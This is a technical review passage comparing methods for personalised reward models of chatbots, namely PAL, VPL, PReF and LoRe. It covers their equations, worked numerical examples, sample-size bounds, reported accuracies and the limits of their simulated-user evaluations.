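$$-\lVert v-a\rVert^2 = -\lVert v\rVert^2 + 2\,a\cdot v - \lVert a\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. The remaining terms are a score that all users share and a weighted sum of the answer's coordinates, with weights that depend on the user. An ideal-point model in $d$ dimensions therefore gives the same choices as a preference matrix of rank at most $d+1$.

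### PAL-A: distance to a mixture of prototypes

In PAL-A, a language model first turns the prompt and the response into a list of $D$ numbers, called an embedding. A small neural network $f$ then maps the embedding into a space where distance should reflect how different people find two answers. User $i$ has $K$ weights, none of them negative, which sum to one. The weighted average of the $K$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$ is the user's ideal point, and $f$ maps this point into the same space. The reward is

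$$r_i(x,y) = -\Big\lVert f(x,y) - f\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k\Big)\Big\rVert^2.$$

Chen and colleagues call the distance itself the reward, so in their notation lower is better. The minus sign restores the usual convention.

All users share the network $f$ and the prototypes. Only the weights differ between users, and because they sum to one, each user has $K-1$ free parameters. With two prototypes, the model describes each user's preferences with a single number.

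For example, let the two coordinates be length and formality, and let $f$ leave every point unchanged. One prototype, at (1, 0), represents a preference for brief and casual answers. The other, at (3, 2), represents a preference for long and formal ones. Answer A lies at (1, 1) and answer B at (2.5, 1).

| Weight on the brief, casual prototype | Ideal point | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Probability of choosing A |
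|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3.25 | 90% |
| 0.75 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 68% |
| 0.5 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 32% |
| 0.25 | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0 | (3, 2) | 5 | 1.25 | 2% |

A's advantage over B, measured as the difference in squared distance, falls by 1.5 at every step because a user's reward differences are the weighted average of the two prototypes'. So when $f$ is linear, PAL-A is a low-rank model whose reward basis consists of the $K$ prototypes' rewards. When $f$ is not linear, the ideal point moves along a curve as the weights change, and the only limit on the rank is the $d+1$ from the expansion above.

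In the same example, a few comparisons can also give an estimate of a new user's weight. A and B are equally attractive at a weight of 0.625, so a user who chooses A must have a weight above that, assuming they answer without error. Comparing pairs that are equally attractive at other weights can narrow the range further.

No mixture in the example chooses A more than 90% of the time. If a user wants one-line answers, even shorter than those the brief prototype favours, no set of weights can reach their ideal point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new users who fall outside the region that the prototypes enclose. They suggest adding or updating prototypes as new users arrive, but leave this for future work.

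### PAL-B: preferences that depend on the prompt

A PAL-A user has one ideal point for all prompts, although the position of an answer can depend on the prompt. PAL-B replaces each prototype point with a function $g_k$ that takes the prompt and returns a direction. The reward is the inner product of the user's mixed direction with the response:

$$r_i(x,y) = f(y)\cdot\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,g_k(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\big(g_k(x)\cdot f(y)\big).$$

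Users share $f$ and the functions $g_k$, and again only the weights are personal.

Suppose the coordinates now stand for brevity and warmth. On a question about a tax form, one prototype points towards brevity, (1, 0), and the other towards warmth, (0, 1). A mostly brief answer lies at (0.8, 0.6) and a mostly warm one at (0.6, 0.8). A user who weights the two prototypes 0.75 and 0.25 gives the brief answer a reward of 0.75 and the warm one 0.65. A user with the weights reversed gives the brief answer 0.65 and the warm one 0.75. On a request for a condolence note, both prototypes might point towards warmth, and then both users prefer the warm answer, by 0.8 to 0.6. PAL-B can therefore represent people who disagree on one prompt and agree on another.

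The second form of the equation is a weighted sum of $K$ shared reward functions, so PAL-B has rank at most $K$. Bose and colleagues likewise call PAL-B a special case of their own low-rank model. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default, because PAL-A can take more engineering effort to train well.

Both versions train in much the same way. The algorithm takes a batch of comparisons from different users, computes both rewards in each comparison using the user's current weights, and adjusts the shared parameters and the users' weights together to make the observed choices more probable. Few-shot adaptation then refits only the weights.

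### How many comparisons a user must supply

Chen and colleagues prove that, for an unseen user who supplies $m$ comparisons after training on $N$ seen users, the expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The second term depends on the user's own comparisons, and it stays small if $m$ grows in proportion to $K$. A similar theorem for seen users also gives a requirement proportional to $K$, provided that there are at least on the order of $D^2$ of them. Without prototypes, when each user has an unrestricted ideal point, the requirement is proportional to $D$, which is usually in the hundreds or thousands.

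This bound doesn't depend on the number of items, whereas the classical limit of Park and colleagues depended on the ratio of items to users. PAL has to learn from the seen users how text relates to taste, rather than learn a separate score for each answer. The first term is the error that remains after this learning, and more comparisons from the new user don't reduce it.

The theorem covers only PAL-A with a linear $f$, and it assumes that the two items in each comparison are independent random points, spread evenly over a sphere. Two answers to the same prompt are usually much more alike than two such points, so comparing them reveals less. The theorem also assumes that all users judge items from the same distribution, but users who write their own prompts may judge different kinds of items.

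The theorem's numbers are also far from practical. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, $D^2$ is about 590,000 users. The exact theorem multiplies the second term by three times a constant that measures how steep the loss function is. If that constant is one, the term is 1.3 for two prototypes and ten comparisons, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 1,800 comparisons. The theorem explains why fewer prototypes need fewer comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee that ten are enough.

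### PAL's own experiments

The main test used the Reddit TL;DR dataset with artificial preferences. Chen and colleagues used a version that keeps only the ten most active workers and replaces their choices with a rule. Workers in the majority group always prefer the longer summary, and those in the minority always prefer the shorter one. The training set had about 21,000 comparisons, or roughly 2,100 per worker. For unseen users, they took 31 other workers, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries, and relabelled their data to match.

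All versions in the table below use two prototypes and the language model OPT-350M. The "Tiny" versions train only the small networks on top of it, while the "Large" versions train the language model too.

| Version | Seen users | Unseen, 10 comparisons | Unseen, 20 | Unseen, 50 | Unseen, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-B-Large | 92.8% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| PAL-B-Tiny | 79.5% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
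| PAL-A-Large | 90.0% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| PAL-A-Tiny | 52.9% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 50.5% | 50.4% |

With a single prototype, which makes PAL a pooled model, PAL-B-Large reached only 60% on seen users. The strongest competing method, P-DPO, which directly adapts a 6.7-billion-parameter language model to each user, scored 91% on seen users but 55% on unseen ones. The gap between the two methods on unseen users is large partly because P-DPO treats all new users alike and has no step for learning from their comparisons, so the gap is stronger evidence for the value of ten comparisons than for the merits of prototypes.

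A preference based on length is also about the easiest kind to learn. It divides people into two groups, and one error-free comparison between a long and a short summary reveals a person's group. The two groups match the two prototypes exactly, so the experiment barely tests mixtures.

Chen and colleagues also tried PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real users' choices between computer-generated images. PAL-B-Tiny predicted 70.5% of choices on test data that did not overlap with earlier training data, against 68.0% for PickScore, a reward model with over 150 times as many trainable parameters. But they used a single prototype because users rarely disagreed, doing so on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one user had judged. They attribute this agreement to the strict instructions that annotators received.

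To create disagreement, the researchers put red or blue filters on some of the images and made one group of users prefer red and another prefer blue. PAL then predicted up to 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model. In another test, simulated users had interests such as art or mathematics and agreed only with statements that matched them. With 10,000 users per group and up to 1,000 answers per user, accuracy on users seen in training approached 100% once PAL had as many prototypes as there were groups.

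Only a numerical simulation properly tested mixtures, by placing each user at a random point between the true prototypes. Using several prototypes raised accuracy by 7% over using one, and new users needed about 40 comparisons to reach accuracy comparable to that of seen users. In all of these experiments, the researchers had created whatever differences PAL detected between users.

### VPL: a code computed from the user's comparisons

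Variational Preference Learning (VPL) also describes each user with a short list of numbers, called a latent code, but it stores no weights for individual users. A neural network called an encoder computes the code from a user's comparisons. Poddar and colleagues first use a language model to embed every prompt and response. The encoder converts each comparison into a vector. An attention layer, which weighs the comparisons against one another, combines these vectors into a mean and a spread for the code $z$. A second network takes a random draw of $z$ and the embedding of a new response and returns a reward.

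Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_i)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C_i)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big),$$

where $C_i$ is a set of comparisons from user $i$, who chose $y$ over $y'$, and $q$ is the distribution that the encoder computes from them. The first part rewards codes that help to predict the user's choices. The second is a penalty for moving the code's distribution away from a fixed starting distribution $p$, which keeps the codes in a region where the reward network has had practice.

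VPL doesn't assume a low-rank matrix, because its reward network can learn to combine the code and the response in ways other than a weighted sum. Adapting to a new user takes one pass through the encoder, with no fitting. The spread of $z$ also measures uncertainty about a user, which the system can use to pick the most informative questions. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed.

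Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language models using UltraFeedback-P, after removing the pairs on which all users agreed. With two simulated groups and a small model, GPT-2, VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of choices and a pooled model 49.8%. The pooled model could do no better than chance in this test because the two groups disagreed on every remaining pair. With four groups, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

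VPL's users also had more questions in common than PRISM's do. The encoder received two to eight of each user's answers to questions from a fixed pool. The pool held 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, a larger model. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey that every new user partly fills in, and they name it as an assumption to relax. If people write their own prompts, the encoder has to infer their preferences from comparisons unlike any it was trained on.

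### Why more comparisons may not help

Bose and colleagues found that neither PAL nor VPL improved much on unseen users as the number of comparisons grew, and that the users' codes hardly changed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that VPL stopped improving between 10 and 20 answers, while PAL started low and kept improving slowly.

PAL's accuracy on new users in Reddit TL;DR also barely changes as they provide more comparisons. This is harmless for PAL-B-Large, which comes within about a point of its accuracy on seen users after only ten comparisons. PAL-A-Large stays around 16 points below its accuracy on seen users whether it gets 10 comparisons or 100. One possible cause, suggested by the theorem, is error in the shared parts, which were trained on only ten people's data here and which more data from a new user doesn't correct. Another is that gradient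 descent on the weights can stop at a local optimum when $f$ is nonlinear.

Having few weights to adjust also limits how much extra data can help, but this cannot fully explain the results of Bose and colleagues. Their own method gives each user a similar short list of weights that sum to one, and its accuracy kept rising on the same data.

VPL is limited instead by its encoder, which stays fixed after training, so a new user's comparisons can change the code only in ways the encoder has already learned. PAL can at least refit the weights when they predict a user's choices badly. An encoder trained on two to eight comparisons also wasn't trained to become more certain after twenty. Poddar and colleagues found that longer contexts improved accuracy, even with some of the answers flipped, but this is compatible with the later reports if the gains come early and then stop.

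The reward network may also learn to rely too little on the code, especially because the penalty in the training objective discourages informative codes. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) changes the design so that the code has more influence when it carries a strong signal about the user and less when the signal is uncertain.

### Were the later comparisons fair?

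Bose and colleagues ran PAL, VPL and their own method on the same fixed embeddings. This isolates the differences between the user models but excludes PAL's strongest versions, which also train the language model. In PAL's own tests, PAL-B scored 13 points lower on seen users when the language model was fixed. PAL-A-Tiny's score also depended on the choice of embedding, rising from 53% to 73% when Chen and colleagues replaced OPT-350M with another small model, DistilBERT.

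The amount of data per person differed even more. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training examples per user, compared with about 2,100 in PAL's main experiment. VPL's training procedure repeatedly draws different sets of comparisons from the same user, and so few examples allow few different sets. These conditions are realistic for a chatbot, so the results are informative about practical use, but they don't contradict what either method achieved with plentiful data.

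*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* gave each method the same number of tuning runs and averaged the results over five random seeds. This is reasonable, but an equal number of runs can still favour methods that are easier to tune, and PAL-A is not easy to tune. The comparison also used simulated users, so it does not show how the methods rank on real people.

Ryan and colleagues tested a modified PAL that keeps the mixture of prototypes but scores a response by its inner product with the user's ideal point, which they consider simpler than a distance. This drops the term $-\lVert v\rVert^2$, which is the same for every user, so the score no longer peaks at the ideal point and keeps rising as a response moves further in that direction. In the worked example above, every mixture of the two prototypes would then prefer B to A. Training can partly compensate by moving the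 points, but a poor score for this version is still weak evidence against PAL-A. The version also differs from PAL-B, because its ideal point doesn't depend on the prompt.

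## PReF: a reward basis learned from raters who judged the same answers

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduced PReF, which applies matrix factorisation to chatbot preferences more directly than PAL does. PReF first factorises a table of users' choices, then trains a language model to compute the item half of the factorisation from text. Like PAL, it can score new answers to new prompts, but its training data must include many people's judgements of the same pairs of answers.

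### The linear per-user reward

PReF gives user $i$ the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i\cdot\phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

The function $\phi$ is the reward basis. In most of the experiments it is a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, whose last layer outputs $J$ numbers for each prompt and response. The vector $\lambda_i$ holds user $i$'s weights, one for each basis function. The experiments use six or eight basis functions.

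PReF's weights can take any value, whereas PAL's can't be negative and must sum to one, so PReF can represent users with opposite tastes even with only one basis function. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on simulated users who often disagreed. With one basis function and unrestricted weights, their model predicted 89% of held-out choices. The method of Bose and colleagues, which restricts the weights as PAL does, got 51% with one function because it then ranks answers the same way for everyone. With two functions it also reached 89%, since the second can reverse the ranking given by the first.

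Unrestricted weights also reflect how decisive a user is. Doubling all of a user's weights leaves their ranking of answers unchanged, but raises the predicted probability of a choice from, for example, 73% to 88%.

### Fitting both factors at once

Training has to find the basis and everyone's weights together. PReF maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood of all the choices, with a penalty on large user weights:

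$$\sum_{(i,\,x,\,y,\,y')}\log\sigma\Big(\lambda_i\cdot\big[\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big]\Big)\;-\;\gamma\sum_i\lVert\lambda_i\rVert^2,$$

where user $i$ chose $y$ over $y'$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem is not convex, because it multiplies one unknown by another. An example with one comparison, one basis function and no penalty on weights shows this. If the user's weight and the difference in scores are both 1, the reward difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If both are −1, the reward difference and the loss are unchanged. Halfway between these two solutions, the weight and the score difference are both 0, so the model predicts 50% and the loss rises to 0.69. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Training can also stall at the midpoint, because changing either number alone has no effect while the other is 0.

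The two solutions in this example are a simple case of a general property of matrix completion, which is that any invertible matrix $Q$ can change both factors without changing their product. Suppose the basis consists of thoroughness and warmth, and a user weights them 0.8 and 0.2. A basis of their sum and their difference, with weights 0.5 and 0.3, gives that user the same reward for every answer, so no amount of data can show which basis is right.

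A suitable choice of $Q$ can make a basis function resemble a named concept such as politeness as closely as one likes, without changing any prediction. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report only quantities that $Q$ can't affect, such as a user's complete reward function. When they want separate axes, they calculate the main directions in which users' rewards differ.

PReF's developers labelled their axes differently. They calculated the main directions in which responses' basis scores varied, then asked GPT-4 to describe what separated the highest-scoring responses from the lowest. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to traits the developers had built into the data. Rotating the basis would not change the labels, but a $Q$ that stretched some functions and shrank others would, so the labels depend partly on how training happened to scale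 the basis.

The penalty on user weights doesn't determine the scale either. Dividing every user's weights by ten and multiplying the basis by ten reduces the penalty without changing any prediction, so in principle training could shrink the weights and enlarge the basis forever. In practice, training starts from a sensible scale and stops after 500 or 1,000 steps.

### Starting from the table of choices

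To find a good starting point, PReF arranges the choices in a matrix with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. The developers then apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into its rank-one patterns in order of strength, and keep the $J$ strongest:

$$A \approx U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad \Lambda = U\Sigma^{1/2},\qquad \Phi = \Sigma^{1/2}V^\top.$$

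The rows of $\Lambda$ are a first estimate of the user weights, and the columns of $\Phi$ are a first estimate of how the two responses in each pair differ on the $J$ basis functions. PReF then trains the language model to reproduce $\Phi$ from the text, and finally adjusts the language model and the user weights together to maximise the likelihood. This last step is necessary because the decomposition treats a choice as a numerical measurement and does not use the Bradley–Terry formula.

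The developers trained ten models from different random seeds to check whether both precautions helped. Without the decomposition, results varied much more between runs, especially for new users. Removing the penalty on user weights also made results vary more.

### Where overlap enters

The decomposition only works if users have judged the same pairs. Suppose choices are coded as +1 or −1, with 0 for a missing entry, and no two users share a pair. Then no two rows have a nonzero entry in the same column, so the strongest pattern in the matrix is the row of the most active user, the next strongest is the row of the second most active, and so on. A rank-six decomposition would describe the six most active users and give everyone else weights of zero.

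*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that PRISM is unusable as collected because its design prevents users and prompts from overlapping. PReF's developers call the learning problem ill-posed without such overlap, meaning that the data don't determine a single solution. This is certainly true if each pair has its own unknown scores, but it is less clear for the second stage of training, where the language model computes the scores from text and similar answers receive similar scores.

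A model that reads text can appear to capture differences between people when it has captured only differences between items. Eldagla and colleagues faced this problem when designing their simulated users. If each user judged only responses written for that user, a single shared reward function could predict the choices by detecting which responses were written to suit someone, without learning anything about individual taste. They therefore had all the simulated users judge the same pool of responses.

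PReF filled in the missing overlap between raters with simulated choices. Its dataset started from 2,262 controversial PRISM prompts, each with one existing response. Qwen 2.5 rewrote each response to suit a randomly chosen participant, producing a pair with a clear contrast. For each pair, GPT-4o chose between the two responses as each of 50 participants, using the profiles they had filled in about their backgrounds, values and preferred style of answer. This gave about 110,000 choices, or 3% of the full matrix of participants and pairs.

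This is plenty of data for matrix completion. With six basis functions, a pair needs judgements from at least six people, and here each pair has 50. Each simulated participant also makes over 70 choices. But GPT-4o made all of these choices, so PReF's results on "PRISM" show how well it predicts a language model's impression of the participants, not the ratings that the participants gave.

### Adapting to a new user

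Once the basis is fixed, finding a new user's weights is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which uses the same kind of linear reward, points out that each comparison is one observation whose features are the differences between the two answers' features. The regression has no constant term, because swapping the two answers has to swap their probabilities. The problem is convex, so it avoids the difficulties of joint training.

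Suppose the two basis functions are thoroughness and warmth, and a new user makes three choices.

| Comparison | Scores of the chosen answer | Scores of the rejected answer | Difference | Fitted probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 81% |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 58% |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 68% |

If the user answers without error, the first choice implies a positive weight on thoroughness. The second implies that thoroughness counts for more than warmth, and the third that warmth counts for more than half as much as thoroughness. Weights of 4 for thoroughness and 3 for warmth satisfy all three conditions. Weights of 40 and 30 fit better because they assign higher probability to the same choices. Without a penalty, the regression would therefore increase the weights indefinitely. With a penalty of $0.1(\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2)$,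 the best weights are 1.44 for thoroughness and 1.10 for warmth.

The system can now predict choices between answers that the user has never seen. If one answer scores (3, 1) and another scores (1, 2), the reward difference is $2\times1.44-1.10=1.78$, so the system predicts that the user will choose the first about 86% of the time.

If the user had misread the third question and picked the other answer, the weights would be 1.53 and −0.83, and the model would predict that the user dislikes warmth.

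The penalty also shapes the estimate for a user with little data. PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which corresponds to a user who is indifferent between all answers. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and penalise the two separately. For a new user they keep the shared part fixed, so the penalty pulls the estimate towards the population's preferences. This seems a better default, since people agree about many answers.

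Adapting PReF to one user takes little computing time. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, measured about a tenth of a second per user for PReF and similar methods. At that rate, adapting to a million users in sequence would take over 30 hours.

### Choosing the next question

Some comparisons reveal more about a user than others. After each answer, PReF updates the weights and then looks for the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. For a pair with feature difference $z$, the uncertainty is proportional to

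$$\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H = 2\gamma I+\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,z_kz_k^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons so far, $z_k$ is the feature difference in comparison $k$, and $p_k$ is the fitted probability of the user's choice. $H$ grows in the directions that earlier questions have explored, which lowers the uncertainty of similar pairs. A choice that the model could predict with near certainty adds little to $H$.

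In the example, one possible fourth question offers an answer that is one point more thorough but one point less warm than the alternative, and its uncertainty is 1.1. Another offers an answer that is one point better on both, and its uncertainty is 2.4, so PReF would ask the second. Its uncertainty is higher because the first three choices narrowed down the ratio between the two weights but left their overall size uncertain.

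PReF's rule picks the second question because it measures uncertainty about the size of the reward difference rather than about which answer the user will choose. The model already expects the user to pick the better answer 93% of the time. Multiplying the squared uncertainty by $p(1-p)$ better estimates how much the user's choice would reveal. By that measure the second question is still ahead, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 4.5.

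The PReF paper proves that, with high probability, the true weights lie inside a region whose shape is determined by $H$. The region's size can grow exponentially with the number of basis functions, so the theorem is of little use for predicting accuracy after ten answers. This doesn't affect which questions are selected, because the same factor multiplies the uncertainty of every pair.

In the PReF experiments, 15 questions chosen this way performed as well as more than 40 random ones. The users were simulated, however. Real people may tire of a questionnaire or misread it, and a rule that selects unusual contrasts may show them pairs they find hard to judge. The system also has to choose the questions, so the method suits a short survey for new customers better than learning from ordinary conversations.

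Two later papers address the same step. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) also assumes a linear reward with known features, but lets the user pick the best of several options instead of two. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) uses the same logistic model to find the response that suits the user best, which can take fewer questions than estimating all the weights accurately.

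### Results on simulated users

PReF's second dataset, Attributes, uses only simulated users. It covers seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour, each with two opposite traits. Each user prefers two traits from different attributes, for instance concise and formal answers, which gives 84 possible users. GPT-4o played every user and judged the same 100 pairs of responses for each, so the preference matrix has no gaps. It saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first response. As with PersonalLLM, a small number of dimensions should describe these users well because the experimenters built them that way.

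Tests of PReF compared it with a pooled model and with a separate reward model for each user, using a measure called AUC. Given one pair in which the user prefers the first response and one in which they prefer the second, AUC is the probability that the model tells which is which. Guessing gives 50%. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF scored 10 to 15% higher than the pooled model on both datasets. The separate models did badly and needed over 500 comparisons from one person to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF.

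In tests on simulated PRISM data, with 40 comparisons from each new user, PReF's performance improved little beyond six basis functions. The singular values of the matrix also levelled off at about that point, so PReF's developers suggest using them to choose the number of functions in advance. These results don't establish that human taste has six dimensions, because GPT-4o may have reduced the participants' profiles to a few stereotypes, and extra weights are harder to estimate from only 40 comparisons per person, even if they correspond to real differences.

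The next table compares PReF with VPL and PAL on Attributes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77 ± 1.8% | 83 ± 1.6% | 85 ± 1.6% |
| VPL | 78 ± 1.8% | 80 ± 1.7% | 80 ± 1.7% |
| PAL | 56 ± 2.2% | 59 ± 2.1% | 61 ± 2.1% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* describes them as AUC in its text but as win rates against the original model's responses in the table's caption. Guessing would give about 50% on either measure, and the methods rank the same, but the figures can't be reliably compared with results from elsewhere. PReF and VPL are level at five answers, and their intervals clearly separate only at 20.

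Win rates matter because the aim of predicting choices is to produce better answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) criticises research on personalisation, including PReF, for assuming that a more accurate reward model will lead to better responses, but PReF's developers also tested the responses. They used the reward to steer a single language model's output or to select from several candidates, instead of training a separate model for each user. With a language model as the judge, win rates rose by around 10% over the pooled model on the simulated PRISM data and by more than 25% on Attributes.

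The same kind of judge compared PReF with the much simpler approach of following the instructions each PRISM participant had written on how a chatbot should behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five answers and 80.2% after ten. PReF probably had an advantage because it had learned from choices a language model made on the participants' behalf, and a language model also picked the winners. The participants themselves might have preferred the responses that followed their instructions.

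### Twenty-eight volunteers

PReF was also tested on 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. The reward basis came from the simulated users in Attributes, so the test checked whether dimensions learned from GPT-4o's role-play could describe real people. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 and used them to estimate the volunteer's weights. The other 15 were random, and each paired an ordinary GPT-4o answer with a personalised one. Volunteers didn't know that the second half was different.

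The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is the only result in PReF's own experiments for which people both supplied the preferences and judged the outcome. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would produce, which suggests that the volunteers differed considerably. Some preferred the personalised answer nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent. The developers think that their seven attributes may not have included anything that the indifferent group cared about. (Their breakdown of the results covers 25 participants, and they don't explain the difference from 28.)

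The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, though. GPT-4o wrote the ordinary answer in one attempt. For the personalised answer, it revised the ordinary one many times with randomly chosen traits, and PReF selected the version with the highest reward for the volunteer. Some of the 67% may come from revision and selection, which could improve an answer for anybody. A fairer comparison would have used a revision selected with a pooled model or with another volunteer's weights. Eldagla and colleagues use the second kind of control when they measure accuracy, scoring each user's choices with someone else's reward function.

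### Tests by other researchers

Later papers have used PReF as a baseline, with less favourable results. Lee and colleagues tested it on PersonalLLM's simulated users. When the users' tastes varied most, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for seen users but only 81.1% for unseen ones. A pooled model got about 90% for both, so ignoring who the new users were worked better than adapting to them. When tastes were much more alike, PReF's score on unseen users rose to 90.4%, still below the pooled model's 94.6%. Part of the reason may be a penalty that pulls new users towards indifference and so discards the preferences that most people share. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues left PReF out of their tests with few comparisons, citing its "unstable performance".

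*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had each method select a text from 64 candidates, then measured how closely its wording matched a reference text. The paper's own method did about as well as VPL and better than PReF on all three datasets, although it used no preference comparisons from the user. In this test, PReF had 16 basis functions on top of fixed embeddings, whereas PReF's developers had trained the language model itself and found little benefit beyond six functions. In both papers, the researchers were introducing their own method, so they may have tuned PReF less carefully.

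Linear per-user rewards may not capture anything personal in real people's choices. Eldagla and colleagues fitted their version to PRISM and to 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each. On Community Alignment, using only the shared weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even for the annotators with the most data. For 60 unseen annotators, adapting to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights, and the difference disappeared with more comparisons. On simulated users, by contrast, a user's own reward function beat another user's by about 40 points.

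To check whether PRISM had too little data per person, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM embeddings that half the users favoured and half opposed. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong personal signal in that much data. They caution that it could still have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings represent differently. The embeddings came from an existing pooled reward model, which may have kept what people agree on and lost much of what they disagree about. The test can't detect that loss because the artificial preference was added directly to the embeddings.

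## LoRe: a shared reward basis learned without common items

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, keeps PReF's weighted sum of shared reward functions but builds those functions on top of an existing reward model, so it can learn from people who never judged the same answer. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues report 71% accuracy with about four examples per person, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. If this result held up, it would be strong evidence that a handful of comparisons from a real person is enough, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

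### A linear map on a frozen reward model

The last layer of a reward model, the reward head, turns the embedding of a prompt and response into a score. Bose and colleagues take a pretrained reward model, freeze the part that computes the embedding, and replace the head with a matrix $A$ that outputs $B$ scores instead of one. User $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y)=w_i\cdot A\,e(x,y),\qquad w_{ib}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}=1,$$

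where $e(x,y)$ is the embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Each row of $A$ is one function in the reward basis.

PReF trains an entire small language model to compute its basis, while LoRe trains only $A$ and the user weights. With five basis functions and 643 users, LoRe has 23,695 trained parameters, whereas VPL's networks have about 2.4 million when using the same embeddings. Bose and colleagues also describe versions that replace $A$ with a small neural network or adjust the earlier layers, but their experiments use only the linear map.

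Training minimises the usual penalty for giving low probability to the choices users made. It averages the penalty over each user's comparisons and then sums these averages, so a person with five comparisons counts as much as a person with fifty. Unlike PReF, the published method doesn't start from a singular value decomposition or penalise large weights. The only constraint on the weights is that they must be non-negative and sum to one.

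This limit prevents a single basis function from representing users with opposite tastes, but it matters less as the basis grows. LoRe with three basis functions can represent every seen user whom PReF describes with two unrestricted weights, because a large enough triangle can enclose any finite set of points in a plane. An unseen user may still fall outside the triangle.

For a new user, LoRe keeps $A$ fixed and fits only the weights. The PReF example used thoroughness and warmth functions and three choices, in which the chosen answer differed from the rejected one by (1, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 2). With the same functions and choices, LoRe's best weights after the first choice are 1 for thoroughness and 0 for warmth, because any weight on warmth would make that choice less probable. The second choice does not change the weights, and the third changes them to 0.57 and 0.43.

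PReF's weights of 1.44 and 1.10 have almost the same ratio as LoRe's, but the predictions differ. For a new pair of answers scoring (3, 1) and (1, 2), PReF predicts an 86% chance that the user prefers the first answer, while LoRe predicts 67%. LoRe's weights can't grow to reflect a user who chooses decisively. If the user had misread the third question and picked the other answer, LoRe's weights would have stayed at 1 and 0.

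Without a penalty, a single comparison can therefore put all of a user's weight on one function. Lee and colleagues object that such methods estimate each user's weights separately, without using the patterns that users share, and do not measure how reliable the estimate is.

### Overlap between features instead of items

The classical method could not predict user A's preference between items 3 and 4 when users A and B had judged only items 1 and 2, and users C and D only items 3 and 4. LoRe computes all items' scores from their embeddings with the same matrix $A$, rather than fitting each item's scores separately.

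Suppose the embedding has two features and there is one basis function, $a=(a_1,a_2)$. To keep the example close to the classical one, let the user weights take any value. If the embeddings of items 1 and 2 differ by (2, 0), and so do those of items 3 and 4, the basis function gives both pairs the same score difference, $2a_1$. Each user then prefers item 1 to item 2 with the same probability as item 3 to item 4. The model can therefore predict user A's choice on the second pair, although nobody has judged both pairs.

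If items 3 and 4 instead differ by (0, 2), the choices of A and B depend only on $a_1$, and those of C and D only on $a_2$. Reversing the signs of $a_2$ and of the weights of C and D fits the data equally well, so the data again do not determine A's preference on the second pair. LoRe does not need users to compare common items, but the pairs they compare must still differ on overlapping features.

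This is a much weaker requirement. People who write about different subjects can still show a shared preference for short answers if the embedding represents length the same way across subjects. But data from people who talk about work doesn't help in learning a preference that appears only in conversations about religion.

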